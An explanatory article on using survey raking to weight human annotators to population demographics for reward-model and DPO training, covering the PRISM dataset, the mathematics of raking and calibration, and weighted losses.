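# Raking human preference data to a population's demographics for reward-model training, and its limits when annotators drop out

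## Preference data, reward models and the population they are meant to represent

Raking is a survey method for correcting a sample whose make-up differs from that of the population it should describe. The statistician gives each person in the sample a weight, then adjusts the weights until the weighted shares of women, graduates, people over 65 and other groups match known population figures. Pollsters do this routinely, and developers can do the same for the people whose judgements are used to train AI language models.

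An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This judgement is called a preference comparison. Developers collect thousands of comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses. They then use the scores to train the language model, so the preferences of a small paid workforce influence the responses that all users get.

The annotators who supply preference data have rarely resembled the public. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) compiles the demographics that several early projects published. In one 2022 Anthropic project, 28 people supplied more than 80% of the feedback. All of them lived in the United States, and none was 55 or older. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project had 40 annotators. Of the 19 who gave their demographics, 17 had a degree, and more than four in ten of those who gave a country lived in the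 Philippines or Bangladesh. All of the British annotators who answered DeepMind's questionnaire had degrees.

Weights can correct this kind of imbalance. They are less reliable at correcting for attrition, the loss of annotators between recruitment and the final dataset, because the people who stay may have different preferences from the people who leave, even when the two groups match on every recorded variable.

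### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for inferring the strength of competitors from the results of their matches. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

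Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities.

The reward model is a neural network that computes $r$. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual recipe, developers take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise the average of

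$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

over all comparisons. The penalty is large when the network scores the rejected response well above the chosen one.

The formula has no term for who made each comparison. When annotators disagree about a pair, the best-fitting score difference reproduces the share of comparisons each response won, so the ranking can depend on the mix of annotators. Suppose 70% of graduates prefer A to B, and 35% of non-graduates do. In a pool where 80% of annotators are graduates, A wins 63% of comparisons, and the fitted score puts it about half a point ahead. In a population with the same preferences within each group but only 40% graduates, A would win 49% and fall slightly behind.

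Developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model $\pi$ so that the reward model scores its responses highly. From the score they subtract a penalty of $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probability distribution of $\pi$ is from that of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

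Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to the penalised problem, in which the best language model for a reward $r$ multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving that for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

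where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. What remains can go straight into the Bradley–Terry loss, and developers can train the language model on the comparisons directly. For the question of representation little changes. DPO fits the same formula to the same comparisons, and an unbalanced pool tilts it in the same way.

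### PRISM

Weighting annotators by their demographics requires a record of those demographics, which most preference datasets lack. The public dataset researchers most often use for this is PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues collected in November and December 2023. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each annotator first filled in a survey about their age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, English proficiency, country of birth, country of residence, and what they wanted from an AI model.

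Of the 1,500 annotators, 1,396 went on to talk with language models. They were asked to hold six conversations each: two on any subject, two on something touching their values and two on something controversial. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening prompt. The annotator rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses. The ratings convert easily into comparisons, with four scored answers to one prompt yielding up to six pairs.

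PRISM's annotator pool is broader than the early ones but still unbalanced. Half the annotators were under 35 and 7% were 65 or over. About 59% had a degree, and 65% described themselves as white. Kirk and colleagues bought quota samples of 386 people in the United States and 341 in the United Kingdom, which Prolific matched to simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. The match was imperfect, and Kirk and colleagues later rebalanced both samples.

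The data give some reason to think the sample's composition matters. One model ranked seven places lower among annotators from Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those from Africa. These groups are small, though (60 annotators were born in Asia), and Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 people produce noisy rankings. Stronger evidence comes from their simulation, which repeatedly let 100 people from the US sample choose a model for everyone, then checked how well the choice suited various groups. All-male panels tended to choose worse for the whole sample than representative panels did. All-white panels appeared to do slightly better than representative ones on the overall average while leaving non-white annotators worse off, so an average over the whole population can hide a loss to one group.

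Two features of PRISM limit what any weighting of it can achieve. First, annotators wrote their own prompts, and older people, for instance, asked more about elections and travel, so giving older annotators more weight also gives those subjects more weight. Second, the models offered too few traditional or security-minded answers for standard training methods to learn preferences for them, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They call PRISM the most diverse open preference dataset before their own, which holds 233,319 comparisons from five countries. Weighting can only amplify choices that annotators made, so it cannot recover preferences for answers they never saw.

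### Margins, cells and the joint distribution

Weighting a pool towards a population requires figures for that population, which come in two forms. A margin is the distribution of a single variable, such as the share of adults in each age band. A joint distribution gives the share of every cell, where a cell is one combination of categories, such as graduates under 45. The table below continues the invented example.

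| | Degree | No degree | Age margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 20% | 25% | 45% |
| 45 and over | 20% | 35% | 55% |
| Education margin | 40% | 60% | 100% |

Margins are sums of cells, so different sets of cells can produce the same margins. If 45% of people are under 45 and 40% hold degrees, the share of people under 45 with degrees could be anything from zero to 40%.

Whether this matters depends on the preferences. Suppose A is preferred by 80% of graduates under 45, 60% of older graduates, and 35% of non-graduates of any age. Given the cells in the table, 49% of the population prefers A. With only the margins, we could conclude only that the figure lies between 45% and 53%. The range arises because age affects preferences among graduates but not among non-graduates. If age shifted preferences by the same number of percentage points in both groups, the margins would be enough to calculate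 the figure.

*Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) turns this reasoning into a method for opinion surveys. The method computes the lowest and highest estimates possible under any joint distribution with the published margins. For a set of Swiss referendums, the ranges were narrow enough to separate regions with high support from those with low support. Estimates can therefore be useful despite missing cells, though Marbach also describes conditions under which the missing cells would matter much more.

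Post-stratification weights each cell directly to its population share, so it needs the full joint distribution. Raking needs only the margins, which is a large part of its appeal, because statistical offices publish good margins but much less detailed joint tables. They limit joint tables to protect privacy, since a table that crosses enough variables in a small enough area can identify individuals. *Multivariate datasets*, the Office for National Statistics' guide to combining variables from the 2021 census of England and Wales, describes this trade-off. Users can build their own tables, but automated checks restrict what they can download, and a request for finer categories is more likely to succeed for a large area than for a small one. The office also makes small changes to the cells, so totals from different tables may differ slightly.

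For a whole country the shortage is less severe, since some statistical agencies release anonymised individual records from which anyone can tabulate the cells. But these records are not enough if the weighting needs a variable that the census didn't collect. Marbach notes that censuses rarely collect party identification, for example, although it is among the strongest predictors of political opinion.

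The pool can also be too small to weight cell by cell. Six age bands, two sexes, four levels of education and five ethnic groups make 240 cells, and PRISM's 341 British annotators would average fewer than one and a half per cell. Matching margins avoids relying on one or two people to represent a whole cell, but the cells' weighted shares may still be wrong. *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for survey weighting, advises against relying on raked weights to describe a subgroup such as young adults.

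### Choosing the target population

The target population is the stated group of people whose preferences the data are meant to reflect. No formula determines this group, so the developer has to choose it. It could be all adults, the people who use AI systems, or the users of one product. The census describes everyone in a country, which may not be the group the developer cares about.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) shows how much the choice of target population can matter. Zou, who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants through Prolific in June 2026. The conventional step would have been to rake the sample to census margins for all adults. Zou argues that this would have added bias, because AI users are younger and better educated than adults in general, and the weights would have made the sample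 match the demographics of a population that includes many non-users.

Zou therefore built a different target, the make-up of the AI-using public, by multiplying the number of American adults in each combination of age and education by an estimated rate of AI use. When the survey was raked to that target on age and education, ChatGPT was the main assistant of 58% of users and Gemini of 25%. Raking the same answers to all adults gave 52% and 31%. It also reduced precision. The effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision, was about 620, compared with about 1,800 under the AI-user target. Only 72 respondents were 65 or older, so weighting them up to their share of the adult population makes the results depend heavily on each of them.

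These figures concern which product people use, and the shift in preference comparisons could be larger or smaller. The argument still shows that a pool made up only of users cannot stand in for all adults, though it does not show that users are the right people to ask. A developer whose system affects people who never open it, such as patients or job applicants, might have good reason to want all adults represented. That developer would have to recruit non-users, because a 70-year-old who chats with an AI system every day may be a poor guide to one who avoids such systems. PRISM helps a little, since about one in six of its annotators had not knowingly used a language model.

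### When representativeness matters

For some tasks, no population is the right target. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), distinguishes three roles that annotators can play.

In the first model, annotators are an extension of the designers, who have views about good responses but too little time to judge every case. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Coyne quotes, states that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". OpenAI favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers. On this model, a demographically skewed pool is not a defect, and raking it to match the public would make the data less representative of the designers' views.

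Annotators' judgments can also serve as evidence. For factual questions, such as whether a stated medication dose is correct, expertise matters more than demographic balance. A wide range of annotators can still help spot harms that outsiders would miss, but their numbers need not be proportional to the population. When the question is what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive, annotators are like poll respondents, and a representative pool is the natural choice.

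Coyne's third model treats annotators as an authority, much like a small legislature. Their decisions bind the developer because of whom they represent, whether or not those decisions are correct. Coyne recommends this approach for politically controversial matters, such as whether a model should take a side or decline to answer. One objection is that the developer hires the annotators and writes their instructions. Coyne replies that institutions often delegate power to bodies they don't directly control, as governments do with independent agencies.

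Raking therefore has a clear purpose when the aim is to estimate what a community prefers or to give a population a say. It suits the first purpose better. Using weights does not make an estimate worse, provided the weights are right. But a legislature gets its legitimacy from random, representative selection, and it is less clear that an online platform volunteer with a weight of five is entitled to cast five people's votes.

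The choice of model also affects the steps before weighting. Coyne argues that developers who want to measure what a community thinks should keep the share of annotators on each side rather than reduce it to a majority verdict, because the split is what they are trying to measure. They also should not drop annotators for disagreeing with the designers or with one another. If a developer filters the pool for agreement and then rakes it, the pool will match the population's age and education but will have lost some of the opinions it was meant to capture.

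## How raking computes the weights

Raking needs only multiplication and division, as an example with two variables shows. Suppose a developer has recorded the age and education of 1,000 annotators. Of these, 450 are under 45 with a degree, 250 are under 45 without one, 100 are 45 or over with a degree, and 200 are 45 or over without one. In the target population, 45% are under 45 and 35% have a degree. Both groups are overrepresented in the pool, where 70% are under 45 and 55% have a degree.

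Every annotator starts with a weight of 1. The developer corrects age first. The under-45s have a total weight of 700 and should have 450, so each of their weights is multiplied by 450/700, or about 0.64. The older annotators have 300 and should have 550, so each of their weights is multiplied by 550/300, or about 1.83. Age now matches the population, but graduates have a total weight of 473 when they should have 350. The developer therefore multiplies every graduate's weight by 350/473 and every non-graduate's by 650/527. Education now matches, but the under-45s' total weight has fallen to 412, so the developer starts another cycle by correcting age again.

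| Total weight after each step | Under 45, degree | Under 45, no degree | 45+, degree | 45+, no degree | All under 45 | All with degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 450 | 250 | 100 | 200 | 700 | 550 |
| Cycle 1, age | 289 | 161 | 183 | 367 | 450 | 473 |
| Cycle 1, education | 214 | 198 | 136 | 452 | 412 | 350 |
| Cycle 2, age | 234 | 216 | 127 | 423 | 450 | 361 |
| Cycle 2, education | 227 | 220 | 123 | 430 | 447 | 350 |
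| Limit | 228 | 222 | 122 | 428 | 450 | 350 |
| Weight per annotator | 0.51 | 0.89 | 1.22 | 2.14 | | |

The under-45s are 38 short of their target after one cycle, 3 short after two and 0.3 short after three. Each weight in the last row is the cell's final total divided by the number of annotators in it. An older annotator without a degree counts about four times as much as a young graduate.

More variables mean more steps in each cycle. A step can also use a combined margin, such as the population share of each combination of age and gender, if the developer has those figures. The name comes from gardening, and Battaglia, Hoaglin and Frankel (2009), in *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data*, compare the procedure to smoothing soil by raking it back and forth in two perpendicular directions.

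### Which weights raking chooses

Many sets of weights match the same margins. In the example, young graduates could have any total weight $x$ from 0 to 350, with the other three cells adjusting to fit, and raking gives them 228.

W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan made raking famous. They published it in 1940, while working on a problem for the US Census Bureau, which needed to adjust a table of sample counts so that its totals matched those known for the population (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Deming, W. Edwards*). Deming and Stephan wanted the least-squares answer, the table that minimises the sum of squared changes to the cells, each divided by the original count. They thought raking found it, but Stephan reported two years later that it did not. Devaud and Tillé (2019), in *Deville and Särndal's calibration*, trace the procedure back to a 1912 paper by the British statistician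 Udny Yule.

What raking minimises is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new weights from the starting ones. Write $d_i$ for annotator $i$'s starting weight and $w_i$ for the final one, with both sets adding up to the number of annotators, $n$. The divergence is

$$D(w \,\|\, d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log\frac{w_i}{d_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the weights have not changed and grows as they move away from their starting values. In the example, the raked weights have a divergence of 0.168. Setting $x$ to 157.5, which would make age and education unrelated, also satisfies the margins but gives a divergence of 0.214. No other value of $x$ gives a lower divergence than the raked one.

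When all the starting weights are equal, minimising this divergence is the same as maximising the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread. By this measure, the developer changes the weights only as much as the margins require. *Optimal Representative Sample Weighting* (Barratt, Angeris and Boyd, 2020) uses this maximum-entropy version of the problem.

### One factor for each category

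The solution has a simple form. Let $a(i)$ be annotator $i$'s age group and $e(i)$ their education level, and let $A_a$ and $E_e$ be the target totals. The problem is to minimise $\sum_i w_i \log(w_i/d_i)$ subject to

$$\sum_{i:\,a(i)=a} w_i = A_a \ \text{ for every age group } a, \qquad \sum_{i:\,e(i)=e} w_i = E_e \ \text{ for every education level } e$$

The method of Lagrange multipliers handles constraints like these by giving each one an unknown number, here $\alpha_a$ for each age group and $\beta_e$ for each education level. The function to study is then

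$$L = \sum_i w_i \log\frac{w_i}{d_i} - \sum_a \alpha_a\Big(\sum_{i:\,a(i)=a} w_i - A_a\Big) - \sum_e \beta_e\Big(\sum_{i:\,e(i)=e} w_i - E_e\Big)$$

At the minimum, the derivative of $L$ with respect to each weight is zero:

$$\log\frac{w_i}{d_i} + 1 - \alpha_{a(i)} - \beta_{e(i)} = 0$$

Solving for the weight gives

$$w_i = d_i \, u_{a(i)} \, v_{e(i)}, \qquad u_a = e^{\alpha_a - 1}, \quad v_e = e^{\beta_e}$$

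Each weight is therefore the starting weight multiplied by one factor for age and one for education. In the example, the factors are about 0.707 for under-45s, 1.704 for older annotators, 0.716 for graduates and 1.256 for non-graduates. Multiplying 0.707 by 0.716 gives the weight of 0.51 for graduates under 45. Only the products matter, since doubling both age factors and halving both education factors would leave every weight unchanged.

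This also explains why raking finds the best weights. The divergence is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum, and any weights that have the product form and match the margins must minimize it. Each raking step multiplies all the weights in a category by the same number, which preserves the product form, so once the margins match, the weights minimize the divergence.

Because of the product form, raking needs only 17 factors, one for each category, to weight the 240 cells of age, sex, education and ethnicity mentioned earlier. But it cannot give a particular combination, such as older graduates, its own correction.

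### The association that raking keeps

In the unweighted pool, the odds of having a degree are 450 to 250, or 1.8, among under-45s and 100 to 200, or 0.5, among older annotators. Dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio of 3.6, a measure of how strongly age and education go together. Raking lowers both odds, to about 1.03 and 0.29, but their ratio is still 3.6, because each factor appears once above the line and once below it:

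$$\frac{(450\,u_1 v_1)(200\,u_2 v_2)}{(250\,u_1 v_2)(100\,u_2 v_1)} = \frac{450 \times 200}{250 \times 100} = 3.6$$

The same cancellation works in larger tables. Tables that differ only by an adjustment of their row and column totals have the same odds ratio in every two-by-two subtable (Arnold and Gokhale, 1994, *On uniform marginal representation of contingency tables*).

The raked pool thus matches the population's margins but keeps the association between age and education found among the people who joined. This is harmless if, for example, being young triples a person's chance of joining and having a degree doubles it at every age. The pool then has the population's odds ratio, apart from chance variation, and raking recovers the population's share in each cell. But if the developer recruited through universities, the pool might contain many young graduates and few older ones. Its odds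 ratio would then reflect the recruitment method, and raking would preserve it.

A developer who knows the joint distribution of just two variables can correct the association between them by raking on that joint distribution and on the single margins of the other variables. Battaglia et al. give the example of raking on variables A and B separately and on C and D combined. This works if the annotator pool has enough people in each combination of C and D.

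### Why the cycles converge

Each step partly undoes the one before, so it isn't obvious that the weights should settle. Ireland and Kullback supplied the main idea in 1968, that each step solves a small version of the whole problem. For example, an age step produces the table with the smallest divergence from the current table among all those that match the age margin. Mathematicians call this a projection, by analogy with dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane.

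Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, found a gap in Ireland and Kullback's proof of convergence and gave a complete one. It uses a counterpart of Pythagoras' theorem in which divergence plays the part of squared distance. Let $Q_{n-1}$ be the table before a step and $Q_n$ the table after it. For any table $P$ that has the margin just matched and puts no weight in the pool's empty cells,

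$$D(P \,\|\, Q_{n-1}) = D(P \,\|\, Q_n) + D(Q_n \,\|\, Q_{n-1})$$

Let $P$ be the final raked table, which matches every target margin. By the equation, each step reduces the remaining divergence by exactly the size of the step. In the example, the remaining divergence is 0.168 at the start, 0.034 after the first age step, 0.003 after the first education step and 0.0003 after the second age step. The divergence can't fall below zero, so the steps must shrink towards zero. When neither an age step nor an education step changes the table any more, the table matches both margins. Csiszár used the same equation to show that this limit is the closest to the starting table of all tables that match both margins.

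Earlier proofs of convergence needed every cell to contain someone. Fienberg (1970), in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, gave a simple geometric proof and discussed extending it to tables with some zeros. Csiszar's theorem requires only that some table matches all the margins while keeping the empty cells at zero. This weaker condition matters because annotator pools often have many empty cells.

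Barratt and his colleagues explain convergence in another way. Instead of searching over a thousand weights, one can search over the multipliers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, of which the example has four. The best values maximise what mathematicians call the dual function:

$$g(\alpha,\beta) = \sum_a \frac{A_a}{n}\,\alpha_a + \sum_e \frac{E_e}{n}\,\beta_e - \log \sum_i d_i\, e^{\alpha_{a(i)} + \beta_{e(i)}}$$

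The slope of $g$ in the direction of $\alpha_a$ is the target share of age group $a$ minus its current weighted share. At the maximum of $g$, every slope is zero, so every margin matches its target. An age step sets all the age multipliers to the values that maximize $g$ while the education multipliers stay fixed, and an education step does the reverse. Because $g$ is smooth and concave, it has no local maxima below the global one, and alternating these steps leads to the maximum.

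Other algorithms solve the same optimization problem in different ways. Barratt and colleagues tested theirs on a US telephone health survey with 437,436 respondents, from which they drew a deliberately skewed sample of 10,000. They then weighted the sample to match 357 known shares, covering age within each state, sex, income within each level of education, and self-reported health. This took about 21 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with 19 minutes for a general-purpose solver. Weighting also reduced the largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution of height and the full survey's from 7.8 percentage points to 0.8, although they had not weighted on height. The test was favourable, though, because they had skewed the sample using the same variables they later weighted on.

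Ordinary raking is usually fast enough. In the experience of Battaglia and colleagues, it tends to converge in 3 to 10 cycles. It converges more slowly when there are many variables, many categories per variable, categories with less than 1% of the sample, or large gaps between the sample and the targets.

### When no weights exist

Raking sometimes cannot match the pool to the target margins, most obviously when a category has no annotators. If the target includes people over 75 and the pool has none, there is no weight to multiply, and the developer must merge the category with a neighbouring one or recruit annotators in that age group.

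An empty cell is harder to spot. Suppose the 250 young non-graduates were missing from the example, so that every remaining under-45 had a degree. The target weights are 450 for under-45s but only 350 for graduates, so they could not both be met. Raking would never converge, because each age step would raise the under-45s to 450 and each education step would push them back to 350 or below.

Not every empty cell causes this problem. If the pool lacked the 100 older graduates instead, the young graduates could make up the whole graduate total of 350, and raking would match both margins. Csiszar's general condition is that positive factors exist if and only if some table has the target margins and zeros in exactly the same cells as the pool.

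A borderline case between success and failure arises if the pool again has no young non-graduates, but the target for under-45s is lowered from 45% to 35%. The young graduates then use up the entire graduate total, so the older graduates must have a weight of zero. Raking only multiplies weights by positive factors, so it approaches zero slowly but never reaches it. The older graduates still have a total weight of about 21 after ten cycles and 2 after a hundred. Very slow convergence can therefore be a sign that raking is gradually removing a group of annotators.

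Margins can also be inconsistent with one another. If totals from different sources imply different population sizes, raking cannot match them all, as Battaglia and colleagues warn. Using percentages removes that problem, but the percentages themselves can still conflict. For example, if a table of age by sex implies that 51% of the population are women and a separate source gives 50%, no weights can match both. The small changes that statistical offices make to census cells can also cause such conflicts. Deriving all the margins from one table avoids them, as does adjusting the margins until they agree.

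Software doesn't always make these failures obvious. According to the paper on the *balance* package, its raking routine stops when it reaches a set number of cycles, when the largest gap between a weighted share and its target is small enough, or when the weights have almost stopped changing. Only the second condition guarantees that the margins match. In the impossible example, the weights at the end of each cycle approach fixed values, so a program that compares one cycle with the next could stop with the under-45s ten percentage points below their target. The package's current documentation, *Raking*, shows how to display whether the routine converged, how many iterations it recorded and its last convergence value. Comparing every weighted share with its target directly is still worthwhile.

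Battaglia and colleagues also recommend that, before raking, the developer tabulate the pool across all the raking variables together, then compare each category's share of the pool with its share of the population. Categories below about 2% in either are candidates for merging, though there may be good reasons to keep one separate. A cap on the number of cycles, such as 75, stops the program from running indefinitely.

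Census margins have no "prefer not to say" category, so annotators who decline to answer a question have to be handled separately. Battaglia and colleagues suggest filling in the missing answers statistically where possible. Otherwise, the developer can give non-answers the same share in the target as they have in the weighted sample. If 4% of annotators withheld their education, the targets would become 33.6% graduates, 62.4% non-graduates and 4% unknown. The weights would not correct that 4% for education.

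The order in which raking adjusts the variables should not affect the final weights, since only one set of weights minimises the divergence. But the *balance* paper warns that raking can be sensitive to order. That can happen if the program stops early or the margins conflict, because the variable adjusted last matches its margin exactly while the others may not. Battaglia and colleagues therefore advise putting the most important variable last.

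### Post-stratification and linear calibration

Unlike raking, post-stratification computes the weights in one step. Each annotator's weight is the target total for their cell divided by the number of annotators in that cell, so the weighted pool matches the population's association between the variables as well as its margins. The method fails if a cell that contains people in the population has no annotators.

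Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, placed raking and post-stratification in a wider family. A journal version followed in 1992, and Devaud and Tillé report that statistical offices now use calibration in almost all their surveys. To calibrate, the statistician chooses a measure of distance from the starting weights and finds the closest weights that reproduce the known totals. The solution always has the form

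$$w_i = d_i\,F(\lambda^\top x_i)$$

where $x_i$ lists the categories that annotator $i$ belongs to as zeros and ones, $\lambda$ contains one multiplier for each category, and the chosen distance determines the function $F$. Kullback–Leibler divergence gives $F(u) = e^u$, which is raking. The squared distance that Deming and Stephan had in mind gives $F(u) = 1 + u$, which is linear calibration. When the known totals cover every cell, all the standard distances lead to the same post-stratified weights. The choice matters only when some cells are unknown.

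Linear calibration adds adjustments together, whereas raking multiplies them. In the example, each annotator's linear calibration weight starts at 2.01, with 1.02 subtracted if they are under 45 and 0.54 subtracted if they have a degree. The next table compares the methods. The post-stratification weights assume population shares of 18%, 27%, 17% and 38% for the four groups, in column order. The last column shows the estimated share of people who prefer response A, using the invented preferences from earlier: 80% among young graduates, 60% among older graduates and 35% among everyone else.

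| Method | Under 45, degree | Under 45, no degree | 45+, degree | 45+, no degree | Odds ratio | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 | 57.8% |
| Raking | 0.51 | 0.89 | 1.22 | 2.14 | 3.6 | 48.3% |
| Linear calibration | 0.45 | 0.99 | 1.47 | 2.01 | 2.2 | 47.8% |
| Post-stratification | 0.40 | 1.08 | 1.70 | 1.90 | 1.5 | 47.4% |

All three methods change which response wins. Raking gives young graduates too large a share, 23% instead of 18%, but this moves the estimate by only about one point in this example. The error would be larger if preferences depended more on the combination of age and education. Linear calibration comes slightly closer to the post-stratified figure, but only because age and education are less strongly associated in the invented population than in the pool. Raking would have been exact if the population's odds ratio had been 3.6.

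Linear calibration has a direct formula. INSEE, the French statistical office, describes it as the quickest of the four methods in its software because the solver always finishes in two iterations. But it can produce negative weights. If the targets in the example were 20% under 45 and 15% graduates, linear calibration would give young graduates a weight of −0.10, while raking would give them 0.14. In reward-model training, a negative weight would train the model against those annotators' choices.

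Raking guarantees positive weights, but it can make some of them very large, which reduces the effective sample size. Devaud and Tillé note that an ideal calibration function would keep weights positive without letting them grow too quickly, and that neither of the two most widely used methods does both. Some methods in the same family keep every weight within chosen limits, but if the limits are too tight, no solution exists.

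The guarantee also means that raking sometimes has no solution where linear calibration does. The pool without young non-graduates is a counterexample to Deville and Särndal's statement that both methods always lead to a solution. Linear calibration would match the margins in that example by giving each older graduate a weight of −1, which is a solution only in the algebraic sense. A routine that fails is more useful to a developer, because the failure shows that the pool lacks people needed to match the population.

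The choice between these methods often matters little in surveys. Deville and Särndal proved that, for random samples with known chances of selection, all the estimators in the family behave increasingly like the linear one as the sample grows. In a large sample of that kind, the starting weights already nearly reproduce the population totals. But annotators on an online platform choose to take part, and nobody knows their chances of selection. Ten thousand annotators with the same make-up as the thousand in the example would get exactly the same weights, and raking and linear calibration would still disagree.

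## How annotator weights enter reward-model training

Raking gives weights to people, but a reward model learns from comparisons, and some annotators make many more of them than others. The training loss therefore averages twice. It takes the mean Bradley–Terry loss over each annotator's own comparisons, then the weighted mean of those figures over all annotators:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i w_i\left(\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i}\ell_{ij}\right), \qquad \ell_{ij} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x_{ij},y_{ij}^{\text{chosen}}) - r(x_{ij},y_{ij}^{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

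Here $w_i$ is annotator $i$'s raked weight, $N_i$ is the number of comparisons they made, and $\ell_{ij}$ is the loss on their $j$th comparison. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, trained on PRISM with a loss of this form, using DPO instead of a separate reward model. They took their weights from a lottery for drawing representative panels rather than from raking, but the formula works with any positive weights.

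Only annotators with at least one usable comparison contribute to the sum, so the developer should rake that group rather than everyone who signed up. For example, 1,500 people filled in PRISM's survey, but only 1,394 of them appear in the 57,750 comparisons that Sana and colleagues extracted.

### Prolific annotators

Without the division by $N_i$, prolific annotators can undo the raking. In the earlier example of 1,000 annotators, suppose each graduate under 45 made 60 comparisons and everyone else made 20. The table shows each group's share of the total weight and the resulting estimate of how many people prefer response A.

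| | Under 45 | Degree | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 45% | 35% | 47.4% |
| Raked, divided by $N_i$ | 45% | 35% | 48.3% |
| Raked, not divided | 62% | 55% | 58.2% |
| Not raked, divided by $N_i$ | 70% | 55% | 57.8% |
| Not raked, not divided | 84% | 76% | 68.3% |

Raking without the division gives graduates the same 55% share they had in the original pool, and response A wins again.

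Dividing each annotator's weight by their number of comparisons makes some single comparisons very influential. An older non-graduate with a weight of 2.14 who made only two comparisons gives each one a weight of 1.07. A young graduate with a weight of 0.51 who made 60 comparisons gives each one less than 0.01. One careless click by the first annotator therefore counts as much as about 127 clicks by the second.

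A developer who finds this too noisy can use $N_i$ as the starting weight $d_i$ when raking and leave the loss unchanged. Raking then matches the margins of the comparisons, rather than those of the annotators, to the population's. The division by $N_i$ cancels the starting weight, so every comparison within a cell has the same weight. Prolific annotators still outweigh others in their cell, which does little harm if they share the others' preferences.

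### Normalising within a minibatch

Training software doesn't compute the whole loss at each step. It draws a minibatch $\mathcal{B}$ of comparisons and adjusts the network to reduce the loss on those. Sana and colleagues use a self-normalised mean, which divides by the weights that happen to be in the batch:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\mathcal{B}} = \frac{\sum_{b\in\mathcal{B}}\omega_b\,\ell_b}{\sum_{b\in\mathcal{B}}\omega_b}, \qquad \omega_b = \frac{w_{i(b)}}{N_{i(b)}}$$

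where $i(b)$ is the annotator who made comparison $b$. Doubling every weight leaves this loss unchanged, and a batch of heavily weighted comparisons doesn't produce an unusually large step. Sana and colleagues found that it kept the size of updates steadier across their training variants.

Self-normalising also introduces a bias towards equal weights. Suppose half the comparisons have weight 1 and half have weight 3. The heavier half should then supply 75% of the total weight. In batches of one, the weight cancels out and the heavier half supplies 50%. In batches of two it supplies 62.5% on average, in batches of 16 about 73.8%, and in batches of 256 about 74.9%. More uneven weights need larger batches to keep the bias equally small.

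The bias is therefore negligible in large batches, but only if the software adds up the weights over the whole batch. If 128 processors each handled two comparisons and normalised the weights separately, a batch of 256 would have the bias of a batch of two. Sana and colleagues avoid this by summing the weights across all processors.

Fixing each group's share of the loss batch by batch causes a similar problem, because a group gets no weight in batches where it is absent. *RM-OPD* (2026), a paper on reward models that write out their judgements, sets a target share of the loss for each subject area and rescales the shares when an area is missing from a small batch. With annotator groups in place of subject areas, a group with a 10% target that appeared in only half the batches would get little more than 5% of the loss overall.

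### Loss weights, resampling and copying

The developer can change how often each comparison appears instead of weighting the loss, so the training code needs no weights. Sana and colleagues point out that the weighted loss is equivalent to drawing an annotator with probability proportional to $w_i$ and then drawing one of that person's comparisons at random.

Loss weighting and resampling give the same gradient (the direction in which a training step moves the network) on average, but differ in how noisy it is. With loss weights, a few comparisons from an underrepresented group represent many, so their errors are magnified. If all comparisons are equally noisy, the variance of a group's contribution is $w$ times its variance under resampling, or 2.14 times for older non-graduates in the example. Across all four groups, loss weighting raises the variance by about 38%.

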